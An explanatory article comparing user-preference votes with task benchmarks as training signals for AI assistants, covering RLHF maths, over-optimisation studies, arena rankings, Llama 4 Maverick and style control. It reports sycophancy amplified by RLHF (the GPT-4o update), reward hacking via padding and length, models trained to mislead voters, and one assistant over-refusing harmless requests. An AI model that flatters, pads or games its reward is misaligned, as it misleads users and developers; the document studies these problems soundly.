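# User Preference or Task Benchmarks: Which Should Guide the Training of AI Assistants When They Disagree

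## What are the two signals, and how do they shape a model?

An AI assistant is a language model trained to answer questions, write text and code, and carry out tasks for its users. Developers guide that training with two kinds of evidence. The preference signal is evidence of what people like, such as which of two answers they vote for, whether they press thumbs up or thumbs down, and whether they keep using the product. The task signal is evidence of whether the work was done correctly, such as whether an exam answer matches the key, a program passes its tests, or a booking goes through.

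The two signals often agree, since people tend to like correct answers. But suppose a company has two candidate models, A and B. Users compare pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which, and they pick A's answer 64% of the time. On the same set of 500 software faults, however, B repairs 330 and A repairs 290. The company has to decide which model to release and which result should guide the next round of training. A similar conflict arose in *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which ten AI agents each trained an assistant from the same starting model. The assistant with the best score on a 2026 mathematics competition ranked eighth of ten with human voters.

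### From text predictor to assistant

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a base model asked for the capital of France may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because [quiz questions tend to come in lists](). Post-training turns a base model into an assistant.

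Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects prompts paired with good answers and trains the model to reproduce those answers token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for ChatGPT, needed roughly 10,000 examples by Lambert's count, and recent recipes use millions. Imitation teaches the model the format of a conversation and a good deal of skill, but it provides no direct information about which of two passable answers is better or what to avoid.

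In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward, and it can come from either signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it comes from people's preferences, usually through a second model that predicts them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, as the practitioners' handbook *What Broke & Why* (2026) defines it, a program checks the outcome, with no person or learned judge involved.

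Many current pipelines use both. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage recipe from Amazon that starts with fine-tuning, continues with reinforcement learning on reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of agent work, and ends with RLHF. The team ordered the stages largely by how easily a model could game the reward. They trusted the preference reward least, so they put it last, where it had the least time to do damage. That final stage raised the model's win rate on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another model judges the answers, from 38.6% to 53.0%. Later stages can still erode what earlier ones taught, because they all change the same parameters. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a software-repair benchmark, fell from 67.8% after the coding-agent stage to 65.6% at the end, though the drop is small enough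 to be noise.

Other developers order the steps differently, and few stop after one pass. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes production RLHF as a process in which teams keep updating the preference data and the reward models. Developers also combine rewards within a single run. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), about a ChatGPT update that went wrong, lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the things the company considers when it sets rewards. So in practice developers rarely pick one signal outright and instead decide how much weight to give each.

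### How votes become scores

A vote records which of two answers somebody preferred. To turn thousands of votes into a scale, arenas (sites where people compare anonymous models) use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor a score and assumes that

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B),

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) squeezes any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%. Fitting the model means finding the scores under which the recorded votes are most probable. Only differences count, so the zero point is arbitrary, and two models that never met can still be ranked through opponents they share.

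On the usual arena scale, a gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A 100-point gap therefore gives odds of about 1.78 to 1, or 64% of votes, as with models A and B above. A 200-point gap gives 76%. Huang and colleagues use this scale, count a tie as half a win for each side, and apply style control, an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The scale gives a vote for a slightly nicer answer the same weight as a vote against a dangerous one.

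An arena rating describes a whole model. Training needs a score for each single answer, including answers nobody has ever read, and that is the job of a reward model. The developer takes a language model, adds a small layer that outputs one number, and trains it on pairs of answers in which people have marked a winner. The training minimises

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where r is the number the reward model assigns to an answer. This is Bradley–Terry again, with answers as the competitors. If the reward model scores the chosen answer one point above the rejected one, it has given the human verdict a 73% chance, and the loss is 0.31. If it has the two the wrong way round by one point, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores apart in the other direction. The judge who marks the winner need not be human. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar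 or more and that of an AI judgement at under a cent, so a good deal of "preference" data is a model's guess at what people would prefer.

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the assistant to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. It is zero when the two are identical and grows as the new model gives more probability to answers that the starting model would seldom have written. The constant β controls how strongly training penalises this divergence. The penalty is useful because the reward model has learned from a limited range of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the assistant's answers move further from that range.

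In the best possible solution to this problem, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(reward/β). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) uses this formula to study how training magnifies flattery. In this idealised picture, training reweights what the model could already write. In an invented example, the starting model gives a plain answer 90% of the time and a padded one 10% of the time, and the reward model wrongly scores the padded answer one point higher. Training raises the share of padded answers to 23% when β = 1, and the same scoring error raises it to 86% when β = 0.25.

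### Checks, rubrics and agent tasks

A verifiable reward comes from a program that checks the model's answer, so it doesn't need a reward model. If the task is to find the sum of all primes below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final answer and compare it with 77, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For code, the check is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the model's solution on known inputs. For example, a test might check that a function for Fibonacci numbers returns 55 for the tenth. Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty for this kind of training, partly because the reward is harder to game and partly to let the model explore further. The reward can still be gamed, since a program that has memorised three outputs will pass a test suite that tries only those three inputs.

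Many useful tasks have no answer key. For these, developers write rubrics, lists of criteria that a judge, now usually another model, applies to each answer. One of Lambert's examples is a museum curator's request for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Some items on its rubric are almost mechanical to check, such as whether the answer names exactly five artefacts and takes each from a different culture. Others require language that "stimulates curiosity", which is a matter of taste. A rubric can therefore favour either signal, depending on who writes it and which criteria they include.

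Agentic benchmarks test work that takes many steps. A typical task gives the model a software project, a description of a fault and a command line. The model has to find the fault, edit the right files and run the code to see whether it works. A set of tests then checks whether the repair succeeded. The score depends partly on the surrounding software, which gives the model its instructions and tools, so the same model can score differently in two set-ups. Developers also use such tasks to provide training rewards, as Amazon did in its agent stages.

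### Three uses of a signal

Either signal can be used at three points in a model's development. It can serve as a reward during training, help a team choose the best of several finished versions, and set a standard that the chosen model must meet before public release.

In April 2025, OpenAI used users' reactions to train an update to its GPT-4o model, to test it, and to decide whether to launch it. The company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training rewards, then ran an A/B test in which a small share of users received the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive reactions. Within days it began withdrawing the update because the model flattered people. An A/B test of what users like is a weak check on a model trained on what users like, because any flaw in that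 signal will tend to raise both the training reward and the test result.

The same flaw also does more harm when a score is used for training than when it is used only for measurement. If a score overvalues padding and the company only uses it to compare models A and B, at worst it picks the wrong one, and neither model was trained to exploit the flaw. If the company trains on the score, the procedure generates millions of answers and reinforces the highest-scoring ones, so the model will learn to pad its answers more and more. The difference is one of degree, because a team that tests hundreds of versions on one benchmark and keeps the winner each time is also optimising against that benchmark, only more slowly.

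### Over-optimisation

This failure is called over-optimisation. It happens when a model is trained so hard on an imperfect measure that the measure keeps rising while the thing it stood for falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, an over-optimised model gets better at earning the reward even on new prompts, but the reward was the wrong target.

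Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the classic measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy reward models on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers, then optimised against the proxies and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell.

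They got this result with reinforcement learning and also with best-of-n sampling, which leaves the model untouched: it draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For best-of-n the gold score followed

gold score = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b), and by d = a/b it has gone entirely. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which moves the peak further out, and more preference data helped as well. The KL penalty was a disappointment. In their runs it acted like stopping the training early, and at any given distance from the starting model the gold score was no better for it, although they warn that this finding may depend on their settings. Nor does removing the reward model remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization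 in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found much the same curve in methods that train an assistant directly on pairs of answers.

How far is it safe to go, then? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tie the answer to the amount of preference data. The true gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K passes log M or so, further training has nothing real left to find. They tested the data half of the law with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and it fitted well, though for the smallest reward models a plain logarithm did about as well. Either curve is very flat. In the law's simplest form, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Buying more votes is a slow way out.

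Both experiments favoured the preference signal in one respect, because they used a reward model in place of the public. Its judgements were correct by definition, so the only error came from the proxy's imperfect copying of them. Real voters can prefer an answer that is wrong or that serves them badly. Gao and colleagues note that this is a further source of over-optimisation, which their set-up leaves out. A reward model that predicted voters' preferences perfectly would still reproduce it.

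## How far do preference rankings and benchmark rankings disagree?

Voters' mistakes matter most to a developer when they change which model comes out ahead. To measure this, researchers rank the same models by votes and by test scores, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's ρ). It is 1 when the rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Published figures range from 0.97 to below zero, depending largely on which benchmark is used.

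### Ten assistants from one base model

Commercial models differ in size, data and much else, so it is hard to tell why their rankings disagree. Stage 1 of RSI Arena, which Huang and colleagues ran from 29 September to 5 October 2026, avoids much of this problem because all ten agents began with the same 30-billion-parameter base model from NVIDIA. Each agent could use up to 1,000 GPU-hours and $300 of credit for its own running costs. The agents were given no target benchmark and were told only that the result would be judged using hidden tests and human evaluators.

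Huang and colleagues scored the finished assistants on 20 benchmarks, 16 for capability and four for safety. Raw scores on different tests aren't comparable, so they measured how far each assistant had come towards the version that NVIDIA itself had post-trained:

progress = 100 × (assistant − base model) / (NVIDIA's version − base model).

An assistant's overall progress is its median on the 12 capability benchmarks where NVIDIA's version beat the base model by more than ten points. The votes came from visitors to a website, some of them at a language-model conference in San Francisco, who asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. Of 1,685 votes, 1,291 passed checks for reading time and attention. The ratings use the 795 of these that came from comparisons without web search.

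| Agent that trained the model | Voters' rating, with style control | Benchmark progress | AIME 2026 (mathematics) | StrongREJECT (harmful help, lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,095 | 76% | 20.0% | 1.2 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,038 | 47% | 11.2% | 34.4 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,025 | 42% | 0.0% | 1.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1,024 | 52% | 6.7% | 1.2 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 1,002 | 57% | 6.7% | 2.6 |
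| Kimi K3 | 982 | 35% | 0.0% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 981 | 41% | 10.4% | 43.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 938 | 45% | 66.7% | 31.4 |
| Step 5 Preview | 934 | 32% | 0.0% | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 887 | 41% | 10.0% | 12.2 |
| *NVIDIA's own version* | 1,094 | 100% | 21.7% | 1.0 |

Benchmark progress and voters' ratings correlated at 0.73, or 0.72 with style control, so style control did not bring the two rankings closer together. The rankings disagree on 11 of the 45 possible pairs of agent-trained models, or about a quarter. The model that GPT-6 Astra trained came first in both.

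Individual benchmarks varied widely around the average. WildBench, on which a language model grades answers to real users' questions, ranked the ten models almost exactly as the voters did, with a correlation of 0.95. Arena-Hard's correlation was 0.85. Both are weak evidence that voters reward correctness, because a model judge can favor long, well-presented answers, as people do. SciCode, which runs the models' scientific code against tests, is better evidence, and its correlation was 0.82. For two mathematics competitions, AIME 2026 and HMMT, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.30. The two long-context benchmarks, which test work with very long inputs, also correlated negatively with the voters' ranking.

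### Why the best model at mathematics came eighth

The model that Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on AIME, three times the score of NVIDIA's version, which answered without a reasoning phase. Voters ranked it eighth with style control and ninth without. Muse Spark had trained the model on long worked solutions, so it reasoned at length before giving a short final answer. The website hid this reasoning from voters. In 8.6% of the model's answers there, the reasoning used up the whole allowance, and the site had to ask for a final answer.

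The website capped answers at 2,048 tokens, while the AIME test allowed 32,768, and 65,536 on a second attempt. The model's correct AIME answers used a median of 6,475 tokens of reasoning, so voters never saw the model under the conditions in which it excelled. Part of the apparent gap between voters' preferences and the model's mathematical ability therefore comes from the different token limits, although a higher limit on the website would also have meant a longer wait.

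Length mattered for the other models too. In decisive votes between answers of different lengths, the longer one won 72% of the time. Its share rose from 57% when the answers were nearly the same length to 81% when one was more than 6.7 times as long. Across the ten models, median answer length correlated with the unadjusted rating at 0.78, slightly more strongly than progress on a dozen benchmarks did. The lowest-rated model, DeepSeek's, had a median answer of 473 characters, and about a fifth of its answers were under 150. These figures don't prove that voters like padding, since a 150-character reply to a request for advice may just be poor. Huang and colleagues think people judged whole answers to their own questions and wanted them complete and detailed, while most benchmarks test one skill in a fixed format.

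The fixed format also caused errors. GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, requires a last line of the form "Answer: X". Step's model left that line out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers and scored 2.3%, far below random guessing. Muse's model left it out of 1,335, often because its reasoning never finished, and scored 10.3%. Of its 249 answers that had the line, about 163 were correct. That share, about two thirds, matches the overall score of NVIDIA's version, though the questions Muse's model finished may have been easier. On a long-context test, GLM's model left a required prefix off the start of 400 of its 485 answers and scored 2.6%.

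Such failures can make preference and benchmark rankings seem to agree more than they do. Muse's and Step's models were also unpopular with voters, so their collapsed GPQA scores helped raise the benchmark's correlation with voter preference to 0.77. Among the other eight models, the correlation using published scores is 0.64.

### Safety followed neither ranking

The agents' instructions did not mention safety, and their models' safety results varied widely. StrongREJECT asks a model for harmful things and gives it a higher score the more its answers would help someone do them. The base model scored 16.9, partly because its answers were seldom useful. The model Gemini trained scored 43.6 and refused only 54% of the harmful requests. Grok's, the voters' second favourite, scored 34.4 and refused 63%, and Muse's scored 31.4 and refused 64%, while NVIDIA's version refused 99%.

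On FORTRESS, a test of adversarial prompts with security implications, the most popular model of the ten also had the highest risk score, 57.3, compared with 48.5 for NVIDIA's version. Step's had the lowest, 17.9, but it also refused 22.8% of harmless requests, ten times the rate of NVIDIA's version. But nine of the ten scored better than NVIDIA's version on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure to lie. A team that picked a model by votes, capability scores or both would still have needed to check safety separately.

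### What ten models cannot show

With ten models, a correlation is unlikely to be due to chance only if it exceeds about 0.65 in either direction. The overall correlation of 0.73 exceeds this, but its 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.2 to 0.9 by a standard approximation. The interval for AIME is roughly −0.6 to 0.7, which is consistent with no relation but also with a substantial positive or negative one.

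The AIME correlation of 0.10 also depends heavily on Muse's model. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of 0.45. Apart from Muse's model, none of the ten solved more than six of AIME's 30 problems, and three solved none, so most of the order below first place depends on a few problems. RSI Arena therefore shows that a model can be excellent at competition mathematics and still disappoint voters, but not that mathematical skill and popularity are unrelated in general.

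The voters' ranking is also uncertain. The 95% interval for the rating of Muse's model is 892 to 988, which overlaps with the intervals for Kimi's, Gemini's, Step's and DeepSeek's models. Each agent ran only once, on one base model, so another attempt by the same agent might have produced a quite different assistant. In a second stage, after further training and with new votes, the overall correlation was 0.30.

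### Which skills arena ratings reflect

An overall correlation doesn't show which abilities voters notice. In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these abilities with factor analysis, a method psychologists developed for intelligence and personality tests. They analyzed the scores of 60 language models on 44 benchmarks. Where models that did well on one benchmark also tended to do well on certain others, they inferred a shared ability. The analysis produced eight factors, which they named after the benchmarks most closely tied to each.

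Thirteen of the models also had ratings on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that LMArena runs. The average of the eight skill scores correlated with those ratings at 0.73, the same figure as in RSI Arena. That match is a coincidence, but the separate skills are more informative:

- General language understanding and specialist factual knowledge went with high ratings.
- Numerical precision, faithfulness to a source and graduate-level reasoning showed only a weak link.
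- Skill with long documents, instruction following and ethical judgement seemed to pay off only when visitors' questions called for them.
- The factor built on strict logical entailment and avoidance of bias appeared to count against a model, perhaps because it goes with cautious or rigid answers.

Maimon and colleagues conclude that voters favour fluency and apparent confidence over qualities that take careful checking. That is plausible, since a voter can see at once whether an answer is fluent but may need an hour to verify a derivation, but their data can't establish it. With 13 models, a correlation below about 0.55 could be chance, and a weak correlation could also mean that voters rarely ask questions that need the skill being tested. GPQA was among the tests whose scores correlated weakly with votes in their data, but its scores correlated well with votes in RSI Arena.

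The eight skills do not predict ratings better than cruder measures. A plain average of all 44 benchmark scores reached about 0.86. One benchmark alone, HotpotQA-FullWiki, whose questions require combining facts from several articles, reached 0.97, although the best of 44 benchmarks will always look good partly by luck. A firmer result is that two models with almost the same arena rating, 1322 and 1316, had clearly different strengths, so a near-tie in votes does not show that two models are interchangeable.

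### One ranking for many users

An arena rating also averages over people, and that average may represent individuals poorly. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) selected the 115 of 13,383 Chatbot Arena users who had voted in at least 25 battles. They ranked the models separately for each of these users and compared each ranking with the one based on everybody's votes. With Bradley–Terry scores, the mean correlation was 0.04, and the correlation was below 0.1 for 57% of the users. They describe a single global leaderboard as actively misleading for choosing a model.

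That result would seriously weaken the preference signal if it held, but the same votes gave a mean correlation of 0.43 under Elo, the older chess rating system, which moves each model's score up or down a little after every battle. If users' tastes were unrelated to the aggregate, the correlation under Elo should also have been near zero.

Few votes per user could account for much of the remaining gap. The average user in the study asked 59 questions about 20 models, which is about six battles per model, and a few heavy users pull that average up. Suppose that all 115 users had identical tastes and that the models' true scores had a standard deviation of 120 points. Six evenly matched battles pin down a model's score with a standard error of about 140 points, which is larger than the differences they are supposed to reveal. A user's measured ranking would then correlate with the true one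 at only about

√(120² / (120² + 140²)) ≈ 0.65.

With three battles per model, the expected correlation falls to about 0.5. So even if users had agreed perfectly, the correlations would have been roughly 0.5 to 0.65, not far above the Elo result of 0.43. This range assumes a spread of 120 points, and a smaller spread would lower it. On these numbers, noise explains most of the gap between 0.43 and 1, though real differences of taste may explain some of it.

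The Bradley–Terry figure is probably near zero because the method is unreliable with so few votes. If a model has won every one of its battles with a user, the score that makes those votes most probable is infinite. The software has to stop at some finite score, so the order among such models becomes arbitrary. Gârbacea and colleagues instead interpret the gap between the two methods as a sign that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual taste.

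One piece of evidence suggests that users' rankings really do differ. A neural network given only the topics and writing style of a user's questions predicted that user's Elo ratings with 35% less error than a forecast based on the average user, and Bradley–Terry ratings with 12% less. But the test covered 18 users, and the researchers had used the same 18 to choose the network's design, which makes the result look better than it would on new users. A more direct check would split each user's votes in half and test whether the two halves agree with each other more than with the crowd. Until somebody does that with enough votes per person, the claim that most users have a ranking of their own is unproven.

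### Llama 4 Maverick

The agents in Stage 1 of RSI Arena had no votes to learn from. A developer who tunes a model for voters can make the two rankings disagree much more. In April 2025, for example, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone could download, and its announcement cited "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". In *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, the software developer Willison first reported that Maverick ranked second on the leaderboard, just behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction saying that the model on the leaderboard was not the one Meta had released.

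LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The released version came 32nd when LMArena tested it. Style control had moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth, so the adjustment accounted for little of the tuning's effect. The difference in rank somewhat exaggerates the gap between the two versions, because many models in the middle of the table were only a few points apart.

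LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and LMArena tightened its policies. Meta had labelled the entry "Experimental". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that LMArena's rules had not specifically forbidden customised versions. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on benchmark test sets.

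The released version ranked somewhere in between on benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page reports an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, and the model ranked 15th of 101 on it at release. The two lists contained different models, so 15th and 32nd are only loosely comparable. Combined scores can also depend on which answer formats are accepted. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis began to accept multiple-choice answers worded "The best answer is A", the index score of Maverick's smaller sibling, Scout, rose from 36 to 43.

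Maverick's clearest weakness was with long texts. The Decoder reported that Maverick scored 28.1% on a test of story comprehension at 120,000 tokens, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 90.6%. Arena votes could hardly have revealed this weakness, because Chatbot Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, or a few thousand tokens.

### Private testing and the published score

The experimental Maverick was one of many variants that Meta tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined data on two million Chatbot Arena battles and identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release. Google had ten between January and March, and the academic laboratories had none. The site did not require developers to publish these variants' scores, so a developer could test many and show only the best. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere,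 which enters its own models on the leaderboard.

Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result even if the variants are equally good, because every score contains some luck. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replies that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

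Singh and colleagues' simulation leaves the size of the advantage unclear. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

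The two sides are measuring different things. If Meta's 27 variants had been identical, each with a margin of error of about ±21 points, as in the Cohere test, publishing the best score would have added about 20 points, which new votes would soon have removed. If the variants really differed in their appeal to voters, with a standard deviation of 25 points, the best score would be about 55 points above the average variant, and about 45 of those points would remain after any number of new votes. Cohere's second experiment suggests that such differences occur. Two candidate versions of a larger model, each slightly better on different benchmarks, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them, though here too the margins of error overlapped slightly.

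LMArena regards a lasting gain of this kind as legitimate. It argued that any substantial boost has to come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best one. This is correct if votes are the goal, but when votes stand for something else, such as accuracy, the same procedure still selects the variant that pleases voters most. Maverick shows how much that variant can differ from the model users receive.

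The parties also disagreed about access to private testing. Singh and colleagues described it as an unstated policy for a few preferred companies, while LMArena said that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many variants as capacity allowed. LMArena promised that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The two sides' figures for the share of traffic that went to open models differ mainly because they count different models. LMArena put the share at 40.9% and objected to Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.8%, which covers only fully open-source models. Singh and colleagues' total rises to 38.6% when models with downloadable weights are included.

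Traffic matters because developers can learn from it. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the arena's data. Prompts also repeat, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 appearing again word for word in January. To test the effect of this data, the team fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, with arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix, and compared each version with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9%, a total gain of about 200 points on the arena scale against that opponent. LMArena fairly objected that Arena-Hard is a fixed set of 500 prompts with no human votes, so the result doesn't show a gain among real voters. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

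## What does a preference vote reward?

An arena vote doesn't record why the voter chose an answer, and voters usually decide quickly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, describe voters as mostly untrained and anonymous, and say they spend perhaps a minute on a judgement. Many pairs of answers take longer than that to read. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes on assistants that search the web, and answers to requests for analysis averaged 393 words. At 240 words a minute, a voter would need more than three minutes to read two answers of that length.

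In a minute, a voter can see whether an answer addresses the request, seems complete, is easy to follow and has a suitable tone, but can seldom check the facts. For example, a voter might ask how long to wait between doses of a painkiller and get one answer of four hours and another of six. Both answers may be equally clear, and the voter probably doesn't know which is right, since they had to ask.

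Citations should help here by showing voters where to look, but few voters seem to follow them. Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check, in about 800 conversations, whether each cited web page supported the claim attached to it. They then added the counts of each kind of citation to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.285 and irrelevant ones 0.273, so both were associated with almost the same gain in votes. These are correlations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways. Voters did seem to respond to what they could see at a glance, such as the name of the source. Citing Wikipedia was associated with slightly fewer votes. In one vote on a sports news question, the losing answer cited Wikipedia and the winner cited a news outlet with fresher information.

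### How style control works

If voters reward what is easy to see, a model can gain votes through presentation alone. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that then ran Chatbot Arena, tried to measure this effect and remove it from the rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* begins by noting that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected.

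The method starts by counting four features of each answer: its length in tokens, its headers, its lists and its pieces of bold text. For each feature f, the difference between answers A and B is

(fA − fB) / (fA + fB).

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. The method then rescales each difference so that one unit is one standard deviation, which makes the four features comparable.

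The rescaled differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula beside the models' scores:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(score A − score B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

The regression estimates the scores and the four γ coefficients together. It can separate them because the same models are compared many times with answers of varying length. If a model tends to win more often when its answer is longer than usual, length gets a positive coefficient, and models whose answers are always long get lower scores. The extra terms are zero when two answers match on all four features, so the adjusted score estimates how well a model would do against opponents whose answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its own.

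Length had a coefficient of 0.249, far above lists (0.031), headers (0.024) and bold text (0.019). Take two equally strong models, and let A's answer be one standard deviation longer than B's with the same formatting. A's chance of winning is sigmoid(0.249), or 56%. On the arena scale, where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, the advantage is

0.249 × 400 / ln 10 ≈ 43 points.

The amount of extra text in one standard deviation depends on how widely answers vary in length. If one standard deviation were a relative difference of 0.3, A's answer would be nearly twice as long as B's. A one-standard-deviation difference in lists adds about five points.

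Forty-three points can change a model's rank a great deal when scores are close. Before the adjustment, five of the models that LMSYS listed shared sixth place. Afterwards, of those five, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4th, Llama 3.1 405B was still 6th, an experimental Gemini 1.5 Flash was 9th, GPT-4o-mini was 11th and Grok-2-mini was 18th. Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th, and a version of ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

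Formatting affected some of these rank changes more than its small coefficients suggest. Adjusting for length alone moved Claude 3 Opus up only two places, to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone moved it to 8th. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the regression divides a shared effect between the two features. When length is left out, the coefficient for lists rises from 0.031 to 0.111. The effect on a particular model also depends on how far its style differs from its rivals'.

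### Tone, emoji and waiting time

By 2025 newer models had become more cheerful. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji counts and tone to the same regression, using a Gemini model to sort answers into five classes from very negative to very positive. With these variables included, Grok 3 and the experimental Llama 4 Maverick dropped in the ranking, while Claude 3.7, which has a plainer manner, rose noticeably.

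The separate effects of tone were small. The largest coefficient in size was −0.043, for negative answers, and very positive answers had a coefficient of 0.029. Length still had a coefficient of 0.238, more than five times the size of any for tone. The coefficient for emoji was −0.004, so emoji did not appear to win votes by themselves. The popular emoji-filled answers probably won for other reasons, such as their length or cheerfulness.

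The effect of tone looks larger in the raw win rates, where very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. But these figures overstate what a change of tone alone would achieve, because they do not adjust for length or for which models tended to write cheerful answers. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% to 46%. Chen and colleagues suspect that some users had asked the model to insult them for fun.

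Voters favoured longer answers in two different kinds of arena, RSI Arena and Scale AI's SEAL Showdown. The *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes votes from people using Scale AI's own chat application, who were occasionally invited to compare their current model's next answer with another model's. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20% of the time. Ties made up part of the remainder.

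Scale AI adjusted its rankings for length, formatting and loading time. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. With all three adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still fourth, Gemini 2.5 Flash was eighth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Adjusting for formatting alone moved OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. Scale AI had shown o3's answers as they came from OpenAI's interface, often without the markup that makes headings and lists appear, so part of o3's poor raw rank came from how the application displayed its answers.

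People tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a wait with careful thought, but acknowledges that something else could explain the correlation. Adjusting for loading time moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh.

Some influences on votes have little to do with the answer. In March 2026, LMArena (now Arena) began turning some ordinary chats into blind comparisons. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if the earlier replies in the chat came from the same maker. Arena added a term for each effect to the regression it uses to rank models.

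### What the adjustment removes and what it leaves

Style control doesn't fully isolate substance, because length and formatting are often part of what makes an answer useful. A worked solution is longer than a bare result, and a list can make instructions easier to follow. LMSYS acknowledges the problem, noting that an explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better.

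The way the regression estimates the length effect makes this hard to avoid. A model's answer may be longer than usual because the model padded it or because it included more useful content. If the longer answers win, the regression attributes the gain to length in both cases. It then subtracts points at the same rate from any model whose answers are usually long, including one that uses the extra words well. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its rivals' would lose 43 points. If half of the length effect comes from useful content, about 22 of those points would be deducted for useful content.

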